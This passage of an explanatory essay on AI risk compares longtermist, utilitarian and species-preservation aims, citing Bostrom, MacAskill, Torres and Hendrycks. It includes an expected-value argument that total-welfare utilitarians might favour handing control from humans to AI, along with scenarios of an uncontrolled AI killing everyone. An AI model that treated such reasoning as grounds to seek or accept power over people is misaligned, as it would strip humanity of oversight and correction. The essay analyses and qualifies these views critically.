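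Like Bostrom's argument about resources, that prediction depends on the more powerful side caring very little about the weaker one. Rich societies support many people who produce nothing, and posthumans who had once been human might remain attached to their relatives. Torres is right that ordinary people would have no guarantee. But people who hope for coexistence don't wish for human extinction, even if their hope fails. Torres's examples include Amodei's remark that digital minds might someday help humanity "transcend its physical limitations," which doesn't call for anyone to die out.

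Prominent longtermists do think that the right successors could be as valuable as people, and their definition of existential risk allows for it, so the charge is accurate about their ideas. It is much weaker as a claim about their intentions, because few have said that people should make way for such successors. At least one effective altruist considers the criticism fair. The forum post *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* calls Hendrycks well informed and urges the movement to prepare an answer.

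### Where the aims lead to different policies

All three views favor preventing an uncontrolled AI from killing everyone, because nobody knows how to ensure that it would leave anything good behind. They differ on policies that protect one thing at the expense of another.

Suppose a world government with total surveillance would lower the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 1 percent, but would create a 20 percent chance of permanent tyranny if humanity survived. Someone who wants only to preserve the species should support it. But Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe also covers permanent tyranny, so by that definition the total risk would rise from 10 percent to about 21 percent.

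The aims also affect how donors divide their money. In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays, MacAskill argued that improving the future may matter more than ensuring that humanity survives. If humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving but would then achieve only 10 percent of what it could, the future's expected value is 8 percent of the best possible. Removing all risk of extinction would raise that to 10 percent, while achieving everything possible after surviving would raise it to 80 percent. This comparison matters little to someone who thinks extinction is bad because it kills people.

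Handing control to AI produces the sharpest conflict. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that people die out if they keep control and a 10 percent chance if they give it up. With 8.3 billion people alive, giving up control would add 664 million expected deaths. But if the machines might create a thousand times as much well-being as people could, someone who cares only about total well-being should hand over control unless the chance of that result is below about one in a thousand. Only extreme doubt about whether machines can be conscious would change this answer.

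That calculation assumes people must decide now. If they can decide later, a longtermist has a strong reason to wait, because even a century's delay would use up almost none of the future. In that time, researchers might learn whether machines are conscious and whether their values are stable.

Waiting does little harm only if human control does not become permanent. Hendrycks imagines a democratic vote to keep people in charge of everything, which some utilitarians would oppose as "lock-in." If later voters can reverse that decision, the question stays open, whereas a transfer of power to a superintelligence would probably settle it. The same test applies to laws about AI. AI Frontiers notes that several American states have moved to ban legal status for AI and to reject the possibility of AI consciousness. If some machines turn out to be conscious, legislators can repeal those laws, although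 the machines might suffer in the meantime.

Hendrycks also wants the government to block the influence of utilitarians inside AI companies once AI can do more of the research. Officials would have to judge employees by their moral beliefs, which is hard to do fairly and easy to abuse. A law could instead forbid all companies, whatever their staff believe, from giving an AI system powers that people cannot take back. The case for public control is stronger than the case for screening employees, since a choice about whether humanity continues affects everyone. *Democratising Risk* calls for democratic governance of existential risk research too, a small field that has so far decided what counts as humanity's potential.
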